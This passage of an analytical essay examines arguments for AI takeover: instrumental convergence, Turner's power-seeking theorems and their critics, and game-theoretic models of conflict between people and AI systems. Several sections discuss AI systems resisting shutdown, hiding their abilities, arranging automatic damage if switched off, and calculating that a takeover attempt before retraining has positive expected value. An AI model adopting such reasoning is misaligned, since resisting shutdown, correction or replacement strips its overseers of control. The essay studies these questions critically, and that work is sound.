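The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). On this view, a highly intelligent machine need be neither ambitious nor kind. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives examples of a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips, to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

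Bostrom adds the thesis of instrumental convergence. He expects a wide range of agents to seek self-preservation, the preservation of their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as means to their goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them with more computers and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to collect hardware and keep people away from the switch, even though dominating them isn't one of its goals. The argument doesn't assume a drive to dominate, so evidence about the temperament of primates doesn't refute it.

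How much power is worth having depends on the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan is that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but a robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee needs to survive for just a few minutes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point and focuses instead on systems with broad final goals, for which survival and resources would be useful on a much larger scale.

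Seeking power also has drawbacks. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be late if it gathered resources first. Some people have told Gallow that such drawbacks would be smaller for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is making an assumption about its desires. He is right about scruples, which depend on what an agent cares about, but less convincing about the risk of failure, because a burglar who is better at picking locks runs less risk whatever he wants the money for.

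An argument for AI takeover has to show that many intelligent agents would seek power, and that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which develops his working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that an agent's other values can limit its pursuit of power. He says that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because they can care at least a little about people abroad.

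### A theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential attempt to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. It appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The world has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next. A reward function $R$ represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with each reward multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

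Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards if its goal is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages this over many possible goals. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the figure finite when the agent looks very far ahead. The definition doesn't refer to other people, so a castaway with a boat has more power in this sense than one without, even if nobody else is on the island.

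For a simple case, picture a robot with two buttons. The left button switches it off for ever. The right button takes it to a junction from which it can go to a library, a workshop or a garden, and it then stays there. Each of these four end states gets a reward drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, and the robot is so patient that only its final state matters to it. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best for a quarter of the draws and the right button is best for three quarters. The junction also gives the robot more power. The best of three such draws averages 3/4, while a single draw averages 1/2. (That 3/4 would change if the rewards followed some other distribution, but the three-quarters share of draws would be the same for any continuous distribution.)

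The theorem requires the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after the other. Given this symmetry, the draws need not be independent. In the example, swapping the labels "off" and "library" turns the one option after the left button into one of the three after the right button. We can therefore pair each goal for which being off is best with a goal for which the right button is best, by exchanging its rewards for "off" and "library". Some goals that favour the right button, such as those that rank the garden highest, are left unpaired.

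Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They prove that the action with more options is best in at least as many rearrangements as the other action. Rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the robot's four end states in 24 ways, and the right button is best in 18 of them. The theorem guarantees only "at least half". The share is larger here because the right button leads to three of the four end states, and it would grow if the button led to more. If the right button led to a thousand end states, it would be best in all but one of every 1,001 rearrangements.

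The result bears on shutdown because a system that is off usually stays in that state, while one that is on can still reach many others. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, so avoiding the ghosts is best for most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

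The tendency depends on the robot valuing future rewards and being able to choose among its possible futures. If $\gamma$ is zero, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the junction, and each button is best half the time. The same happens if the robot is patient but a throw of a die decides whether it goes to the library, the workshop or the garden. It then compares one randomly drawn reward with the average of three, and each is equally likely to be higher.

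Even an agent that can choose sometimes does better to pass up power. Suppose a side road leads to one village and then back to the crossroads, while the main road leads to two other villages and doesn't come back. A traveller on the side road can still reach all three villages, so she has more power there than on the main road (3/4 against 2/3, with the same even draws). But the side road is the best choice only if she most wants its village, which happens in a third of the draws. Turner and colleagues give a case with these same figures to show that the definition of power doesn't by itself make seeking power optimal.

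They only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Even where the theorem applies, some goals favour shutdown. In the robot example, these make up a quarter of the goals drawn, while a strict law would allow no exceptions.

### What counting goals can show

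Thorstad's main objections are to the step from counting possible goals to predicting behaviour. He imagines that engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the robot example, replacing "off" with ten dream states would make the left button best for 10 draws in 13, or about 77%.

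This probably wouldn't make a dangerous machine harmless, because a sophisticated agent would presumably treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. If so, the number of states each button leads to doesn't determine which button the agent prefers, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. A defender could reply that dream states differ only inside the machine, while a library and a workshop differ in ways that usually matter for an agent's goals. That seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents have, and the counting argument was meant to make such assumptions unnecessary.

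Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't shape his values by rearranging them at random, and training doesn't shape a machine's goals that way either.

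Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns her an independent random value for each way the world could turn out. In any one-off choice between two acts, her desires are then as likely to favour one as the other. Among three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act whose results are predictable. This is because the value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, which tends to be middling, while an act with a predictable result can be extremely good. The bias is slight: in one of his illustrations, her chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

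For choices made in stages, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards acts that leave more choices for later. He finds none towards survival, resources or technology as such. These biases can conflict with the one against leaving things to chance. A powerful new machine would have more choices later if it stayed on, but staying on might well leave more to chance than shutting down. Gallow has said he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in such a case.

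His assumption that values are independent is doubtful, though. An agent that likes paperclips in one possible world will probably like them in a world that differs only in the weather. If similar outcomes have similar values, an agent can have a goal such as making paperclips, and steel and electricity become useful again. The same doubt applies to the rearrangements in Turner's theorem, which also scramble the values of similar states.

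### Would an agent keep its goals?

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will stop making them. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires this. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. They argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

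A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objected that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and knows her choice will prevent it. The objection is persuasive if wanting a blue wall includes wanting it to be blue tomorrow, as it usually does for people.

The disagreement becomes clearer in symbols. Let $V_t$ be the agent's goal at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise either of two sums:

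$$\sum_t V_{0}(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_{t}(s_t).$$

The sum on the left uses today's goal to value every future day, and the sum on the right values each day by the goal the agent will have on that day. Suppose a machine would make ten paperclips a day for ten days, but after the first day it could become a baker that makes ten cakes a day instead. By today's goal, the change would mean a loss of 90 paperclips. By the other sum, the machine would lose nothing if it will value each cake as much as it now values a paperclip.

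Another participant argued that people will probably build machines of the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that aren't. He added that the second kind would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for such reasons. His paper denies only that one can predict this from instrumental rationality alone, without knowing anything about how the agent works. It doesn't challenge the rest of Bostrom's list, and a machine that didn't care about its future goals could still seize resources for its current ones.

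### Pseudo-agents

All these arguments assume an agent that consistently pursues a goal, an assumption Grace (2022) questions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs. Grace agrees that such an agent would quickly take an interest in controlling everything, at least for many rankings. But consistent maximisation, she writes, is an assumption and "not a law of physical systems". A system can often bring about some result without taking every opportunity to do so.

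Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without maximising anything. Every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation. They range from systems like a thermostat to systems that would keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace imagines a household robot made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to get houses tidied, let alone seizing a power station. An AI system might likewise plan a supermarket chain's strategy as a good manager would, because its makers gave it that pattern of behaviour.

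The usual reply is that several pressures push systems towards maximisation. One arises because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Starting with an apple, it would pay a penny to swap it for a pear and another to swap the pear for an orange. It would then accept a banana for the orange and pay a third penny to get an apple back. It ends up three pennies poorer with the apple it started with, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always leads to consistency. The agent might notice a conflict over oranges and lower their value to that of pears, but its preferences would still form a circle.

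Other pressures come from customers and from training. A system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective saves its owner from having to specify the steps. But owners also dislike surprises, and Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She guessed in 2022 that training produced something closer to the robot with reflexes, and she thought most demand might be for systems that turn an input into an output. That guess now looks dated, because companies sell agents that carry out long tasks and train models with rewards for results that a program can check. Such training reinforces any method that works, including ones its designers didn't foresee. It makes systems more like maximisers, though nobody has shown how much more, or how much would be dangerous.

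### Goals that come from training

Turner's theorem is about optimal policies, and no large AI system has one. Turner and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, noting that some choice of lottery ticket would make the reader rich, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. What an agent can achieve depends on which policies it can find, so an agent gains power as it learns how its environment works.

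Later theorems relax the requirement of optimality. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that it is enough for an agent's choices to change with its goal, even if it chooses badly. Suppose the robot with two buttons heads for its favourite end state 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It still presses the right-hand button in three quarters of cases. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered trained agents, replacing the random goal with one picked at random from the many that fit the rewards the agent received in training. They proved that, under some simplifying conditions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a situation it hasn't met before.

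The main question is therefore how much training fails to rule out, and simple systems have learned some odd goals. Thorstad describes one whose designers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when they were plentiful and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are much less prone to such mistakes because they have learned from text on nearly every subject. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

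This is good evidence that the model understands what people want. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals implies. Turner has since raised a related doubt on the other side of the debate, about treating his theorem as a forecast of power-seeking. He argues that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the resulting system need not want reward.

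Some recent work treats instrumental convergence as a conditional claim and looks for evidence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument cannot show that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to switch off without substantial extra assumptions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines versions of an open language model, OLMo-3, saved at different stages of training. A second model scores their answers from 0 to 1 for signs of aims such as self-preservation, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The scores can show whether such reasoning becomes more common during training, but they measure what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

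The theorems thus apply to a trained system only as far as training leaves its goals open. Suppose training gives 99 robots out of 100 a goal that favours being off, and gives the last a random one. The chance that any given robot resists shutdown then falls from 75% to 0.75%. Nobody knows the real proportions. Companies want systems that can finish long and ambitious projects, and money, computing power and staying switched on all help with that. Training a system to pursue such projects could even make it more inclined to seek power than a random goal would, unless training also produces something like Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank.

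## Models of conflict: must the more intelligent side win?

Even an AI system that wanted power over people might fail to get it, unless the contest claim is true and the more intelligent side must win. Military analysts, economists and game theorists have built mathematical models of conflict for about a century. These models can't predict a real war, but they show what one has to assume before either side is certain to win.

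### The jungle economy

In the standard economic model of exchange, people get what they want by trading. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) replaced trade with force. Agents have a fixed ranking by strength, which everyone knows, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. With ten people and ten houses, the strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite of the other nine, and the weakest gets the last one. The strongest leaves nine houses to the others only because each person can use just one. Piccione and Rubinstein note that without limits of this kind, the strongest agent would get everything and the model would be "uninteresting".

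The economist Joshua Gans removed the limit to study AI takeover. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he added to the jungle an AI system that is stronger than any human and always has a use for more resources, for example to make paperclips. He concluded that the only stable outcome is for the AI system to take everything. He leaves out the proof, which he calls trivial. The AI system can take resources from anyone and always has a use for more, so any outcome that leaves humans with some resources is unstable.

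Intelligence plays no part in this result. Piccione and Rubinstein say that their model leaves out where strength comes from, and that it assumes agents lose nothing by using force and can't form coalitions. In a later textbook version, *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) point out that strength can also come from rhetoric or charm, so intelligence could be one source of it. Someone would still have to show that intelligence gives an agent enough strength to outrank everyone else.

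The ban on coalitions matters just as much. Suppose human strengths run from 0 to 1 and the AI system has a strength of 1.1. It can rob any single person, but if allies could add their strengths together, two people with a strength of 0.6 each would be stronger than it.

Gans himself drops the assumption that power is free. In a second version of his model, the AI system starts with no strength and has to spend resources to acquire it. With strength $y$ it can take what everyone weaker than $y$ holds, so it chooses $y$ to maximise

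$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y),$$

where $f(s)$ is what a person of strength $s$ holds and $c(y)$ is the cost of reaching strength $y$. Suppose that people hold equal amounts, adding up to 1, and that the cost is $y^2$. The AI system then does best at $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$. It robs the weaker half of humanity and stops, because any further strength would cost more than it brought in. If the cost were only $0.4y^2$, it would go on until it had everything. The outcome depends on the price of power, and the model leaves that price open.

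Gans also gives a reason why a very intelligent system might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI system, such as one built to make paperclips, can gain power only by switching on a separate AI system that specialises in gathering it. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and have different goals, so it would take the paperclip maker's resources, just as people fear AI will take theirs. An intelligent paperclip maker would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a system can improve itself while keeping its own goals. The danger also remains if people build a power-gathering system by mistake.

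### When knowledge hurts

Perhaps intelligence guarantees victory indirectly, because the more intelligent side knows more. For someone acting alone, free information never does harm on average. A woman who hears a weather forecast can ignore it and take her umbrella anyway. The statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise in the early 1950s by proving that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first.

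This stops being true when other people react to what someone knows. Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. Bob decides whether to play, and then Ann names a colour.

| | Bob plays | Bob stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Ann names the right colour | Ann 3, Bob −1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Ann names the wrong colour | Ann 1, Bob 3 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

If Ann hasn't seen the card, she will be right half the time. Bob gains 1 on average, so he plays, and Ann gains 2 on average. If Bob knows that Ann has seen the card, he expects her to name the right colour, since she gets 3 for that and only 1 otherwise. He would lose by playing, so he declines and Ann gets nothing. Promising to guess won't help her, because she would do better by breaking the promise once Bob agreed to play. Ann is worse off because Bob knows she has seen the card. If she had looked in secret, he would have played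 and she would have gained 3.

Sellers of used cars have the same problem. Buyers know that the seller knows the car's faults, so they offer less, even for a good car. An AI system with a reputation for outwitting everyone it deals with might likewise find few people willing to negotiate with it.

This protects people only while the AI system needs something that they can refuse to give. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, extra knowledge can't reduce the result a player can guarantee herself, even if her opponent knows she has it. Ann's knowledge hurts her because she and Bob both gain from playing. Extra knowledge wouldn't hurt an AI system in this way if the system could take what it wanted without anyone's consent.

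### A long memory against a short one

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Researchers often study games in which the same two players repeat this choice indefinitely, and one might expect the player with the better memory to have an advantage.

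Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a longer memory need not give a player an advantage. If one player follows a fixed rule that depends only on the last round, an opponent who remembers every round can do no better than one who remembers only the last. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) explains why. A player with a long memory can follow elaborate patterns, but a player with a short memory can't respond to any part of a pattern that extends beyond his memory.

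Some of these simple rules are surprisingly effective. One of them gives the following chances of cooperating in the next round.

| Last round | Chance that the rule cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the rule's player cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the average score of the player using this rule ends up three times as far above 1 point a round as the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives the player about 3.73 points a round and the opponent about 1.91, or 2.73 and 0.91 above 1. A player following a fixed rule of four numbers can therefore outscore a much more intelligent opponent in this game.

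According to *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), a player who recognises the rule faces an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The genius can reject the division by always defecting, which brings both averages down to 1. She then loses 0.91 points a round and the extortionist loses 2.73. That pressure might make a person give in, but it can't change a rule written on a slip of paper.

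Memory is also only one part of intelligence, and it becomes more useful when there are several opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) presents evidence that strategies with longer memories can then beat those based only on the last round. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in simulated populations where successful players were more likely to leave copies of themselves. Strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well against a single opponent. Some strategies the researchers trained by artificial evolution developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) gives one reason why memory could matter in a population. Long memories may help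 two players who both have them do better against each other, even though a long memory gains a player nothing against an opponent with a short one.

Even so, no strategy is best everywhere. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of computer tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every type of tournament.

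### Chicken and the power of commitment

The slip of paper wins because its choice is fixed. The game of chicken shows the same advantage more starkly. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other driver gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if neither does, each loses 10.

The strategist Herman Kahn suggested in the 1960s that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. The other driver then has to choose between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 by crashing. The more reliably she reasons, the more certain she is to swerve. Kahn also thought it could help to get into the car drunk. A driver who plainly can't respond to danger has an advantage over one known to respond sensibly.

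Commitment doesn't always favour the less intelligent driver. The more intelligent one may be the first to think of removing her steering wheel, or may keep her eyes shut so that the other driver can't influence her by removing his. If both remove their wheels at once, they crash, however intelligent they are.

People could use commitment against an AI system, for example by setting a timer that cuts the power to a data centre every night unless several people in different places renew it. Threats and clever arguments wouldn't affect the timer, and persuading one of those people wouldn't be enough to keep the power on. An AI system could use commitment too, for example by arranging for damage to follow automatically if anyone shut it down. The outcome depends on who commits first and whether the other side can see and believe the commitment. Intelligence helps with both, but a simple machine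 can keep a commitment as firmly as an intelligent one.

### Lanchester's square law

In an open fight, a smaller side might make up for its numbers with better tactics, aim or equipment. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better it would have to be in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. Suppose that two armies of $x$ and $y$ soldiers can all fire at each other. Each soldier in the first army puts $\alpha$ enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the second puts out $\beta$. The losses are then

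$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\beta y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\alpha x.$$

Under these equations, $\alpha x^2 - \beta y^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, because its rate of change is $-2\alpha\beta xy + 2\alpha\beta xy = 0$. If this quantity is positive at the start, the first army still has soldiers left when the second has none. An army's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number.

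Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as good to break even, and an army outnumbered ten to one needs soldiers a hundred times as good.

Lanchester's law doesn't hold for every kind of fighting. In a narrow mountain pass, where only a few soldiers on each side can fight at once, an army's strength is simply quality times number, and tenfold quality makes up for being outnumbered ten to one. A clever commander may look for such a pass or try to divide the enemy. With soldiers of equal quality, an army of 1,000 loses to an army of 1,400 in a single battle. If it can fight the larger army's two halves of 700 separately, it wins the first battle with about 714 soldiers left and the second with about 141. To beat an enemy ten times its size this way, though, it would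 have to split the enemy into more than a hundred parts and fight them one at a time.

Some historical conquerors won against long odds by dividing their opponents. An AI system might also add to its own numbers, so that the square law worked in its favour. A program can copy itself much faster than people can raise and train an army, provided it has computers to run the copies on. To fight physically, the copies would also need machines to control, which somebody would have to make.

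### The paradox of power

Lanchester's equations leave no room for luck. The side with even slightly more fighting strength always wins. Economists usually work with a contest success function instead, which gives each side's chance of winning or its share of the spoils. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe the most common one, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced:

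$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}.$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the resources each side spends on fighting, and $m$ measures how decisive an advantage is. If one side spends 30 and the other 10, the larger spender gets 75% when $m$ is 1 and about 96% when $m$ is 3. A higher $m$ means luck matters less. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that Lanchester's model is the case in which $m$ goes to infinity.

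Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that in contests like this the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Suppose one side has 100 units and the other 60. Each can use a unit either to fight or to produce goods, and they fight over their combined output. With $m = 1$, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas give the following result.

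| | Richer side | Poorer side |
|---|---|---|
| Resources at the start | 100 | 60 |
| Spent on fighting | 40 | 40 |
| Used to produce goods | 60 | 20 |
| Share of the 80 goods produced | 40 | 40 |

The richer side has more to lose by fighting harder, since every unit it moves from production to fighting shrinks a stock of goods that it mostly produces itself. The poorer side loses less by fighting and gains more from taking goods. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in laboratory games and found some support for it. The paradox has limits, though. If the poorer side had started with only 20 units, it would have spent them all on fighting and still received just 41% of the goods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the two sides need not end up equal if each one's work makes the other's more productive. Hirshleifer also found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer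 side when conflict is decisive enough.

An advantage in skill can be analysed in the same model. The figures that follow are a new calculation rather than published results. Suppose that each side has 100 units, that $m = 1$, and that every unit the more skilful side spends on fighting counts as $b$ units. Its share of the goods is then $bG_1/(bG_1 + G_2)$, and the two sides produce $Y = 200 - G_1 - G_2$ goods between them. Each side increases its spending on fighting until the larger share it would gain from another unit is worth no more than the goods it would give up:

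$$\frac{bG_2\,Y}{(bG_1+G_2)^2} = \frac{bG_1}{bG_1+G_2}, \qquad \frac{bG_1\,Y}{(bG_1+G_2)^2} = \frac{G_2}{bG_1+G_2}.$$

Dividing the left equation by the right one gives $G_2 = \sqrt{b}\,G_1$, so the less skilful side spends more. The share of the more skilful side comes to

$$\frac{\sqrt{b}}{1+\sqrt{b}}.$$

If the more skilful side is four times as effective, it gets two thirds of the goods, and if it is a hundred times as effective, it gets about 91%. In both cases the fighting halves total production from 200 to 100. Even with a hundredfold advantage, the more skilful side ends up with about 91 goods, fewer than the 100 it could have made if the two sides had left each other alone.

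When conflict is more decisive, the winner again takes nearly everything. With equal resources, the same calculation gives the more skilful side these shares.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Four times as effective | A hundred times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 79% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | over 99% |

In the two lower rows, the weaker side puts everything it has into the fight, so it has nothing left to make up for its disadvantage. A modest difference in skill can therefore decide almost everything in one kind of conflict and much less in another. Nobody knows how decisive a conflict between people and AI systems would be. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from data, even for ordinary conflicts.

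The paradox of power isn't always reassuring for people, either. Suppose an AI system has only 10 units against humanity's 100 but is a hundred times as effective at fighting. With $m = 1$, it spends 5 units on fighting and people spend 50. With the rest, they produce 55 goods between them, and the AI system gets 50. That is ten elevenths, the same share as a system that started with equal resources, so starting out poor doesn't reduce its share.

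Intelligence might make a side better at producing goods rather than at fighting, as assumed so far. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive side then gets the smaller share, because it gives up more production when it fights. With equal resources and $m = 1$, a side that is four times as productive gets only a third of the goods. If it is four times as good at both producing and fighting, it gets about 55%, by a further calculation.

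The model assumes that everything either side produces can be seized, which is rarely true where courts and police protect property. It also ignores the possibility that one side wants to win more than the other. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper covers this case with a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. In one of his examples, the sides are equally good at fighting, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 on the contest and gets 93% of the prize, while the other spends nothing.

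### Why fight at all?

If fighting wastes so much, both sides should prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon developed this argument in 1995 in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose that two sides dispute a prize worth 100, that an AI system would win a war with probability $p$, and that war would cost the system $c_A$ and people $c_H$. The AI system can expect $100p - c_A$ from fighting, and people can expect $100(1-p) - c_H$. Both therefore prefer any agreement that gives the AI system an amount $x$ such that

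$$100p - c_A < x < 100p + c_H.$$

There is always such an agreement as long as fighting does some damage and the sides can divide the prize. If the AI system has a 90% chance of winning and war does 5 units of damage to each side, any deal that gives it between 85 and 95 is better for both than war. If its chance is 30%, the range is from 25 to 35. In this model, greater intelligence changes the terms of the deal by changing $p$, but it doesn't give either side a reason to fight.

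A peaceful deal can still be a very bad one. People who keep 10 out of 100 because they would lose a war have avoided the war but are still dominated. Rubinstein makes a similar point about the jungle, where the weaker agent may hand over his goods without resisting if everyone knows who is stronger.

Fearon then asked why wars happen anyway. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. An AI system might hide its abilities to keep the advantage of surprise, and people might then refuse terms they would have accepted had they known. Announcing its strength may not help the system, because a weak system would have the same reason to boast.

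The other main reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will have a 90% chance next year, and that most of the prize lies in the future. If people fight now, they can expect 65. If they wait, the AI system can demand as much as 95 next year and leave them with 5. Both sides would be better off with a lasting agreement that gave the AI system 30 and people 70. The system could promise this today, but nothing would make it keep its word once it was stronger. People might therefore attack while they could still expect to win, even if they knew the odds exactly.

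Greater foresight may make this problem worse. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that fighting can change the balance of power for years to come, so a side that cares more about the future may be more willing to fight now. Chang and Luo (2017) argue in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* that each side has to keep arming during peace to get good terms, and that under some conditions this takes so many resources that both would rather fight.

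An AI system can face the same commitment problem from the other side. If its developers plan to retrain or replace it next month, it may never have a better chance of winning than it has today. Suppose that it values winning at 100 and has a 20% chance of success, that the attempt would reduce its payoff by 5 whether or not it wins, and that it expects to get nothing if it waits. Trying has an expected value of 15, even though it will probably lose. A promise to respect some of its goals after the replacement could give it a better alternative, but only if it had reason to believe that people would keep the promise.

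## Experiments with unequal players

Games are a good way to measure how far skill can make up for a bad start, because the players can begin with unequal forces, repeat the contest hundreds of times and agree on who won. If the contest claim were a strict law, the better player would win every time, however large her handicap.

### Ratings and odds

Chess players compare their strength by Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score in a game is

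$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so two equal players each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect 10/11, or about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies her odds by ten, so a lead of 800 points gives her about 99%, but no lead gives her 100%. After each game, a player's rating rises if she scored more than expected and falls if she scored less. A strong club player might have a rating of 2000, an international master about 2400, and the best players in the world a little over 2800.

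The post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* uses the same kind of arithmetic to argue that a more intelligent AI would practically never lose. Its example is a team game called "Dota 2", which the author says may or may not be related to the real video game. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has about 2,000. Each extra 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team wins, so one step up turns an even game into a 75% chance of winning. Going from 2,000 to 14,000 takes eight such steps, so the odds become $3^8 = 6{,}561$ to 1 in the stronger player's favor. The author thinks the real odds would be longer still, because good players have had their exploitable weaknesses "sanded off".

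These figures are assumptions, not match results, but the multiplication is correct if they are accepted. On the Elo scale, tripling the odds takes about 191 points, and all eight steps take about 1,530. That is more than the gap between a club player and the world champion, so the post's title understates the superiority by calling it slight. A player who is only one step ahead still loses a quarter of the time.

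Small advantages add up when players meet often and a single loss does little harm. Someone who wins 55% of games has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101. But their chance of winning ten games in a row is only about 0.25%, so a small advantage is little help to someone who must win every time. An AI system would be in that position if people would shut it down after one failed attempt to seize power, and so would people if a single success by an AI system were permanent.

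### A king and eight pawns

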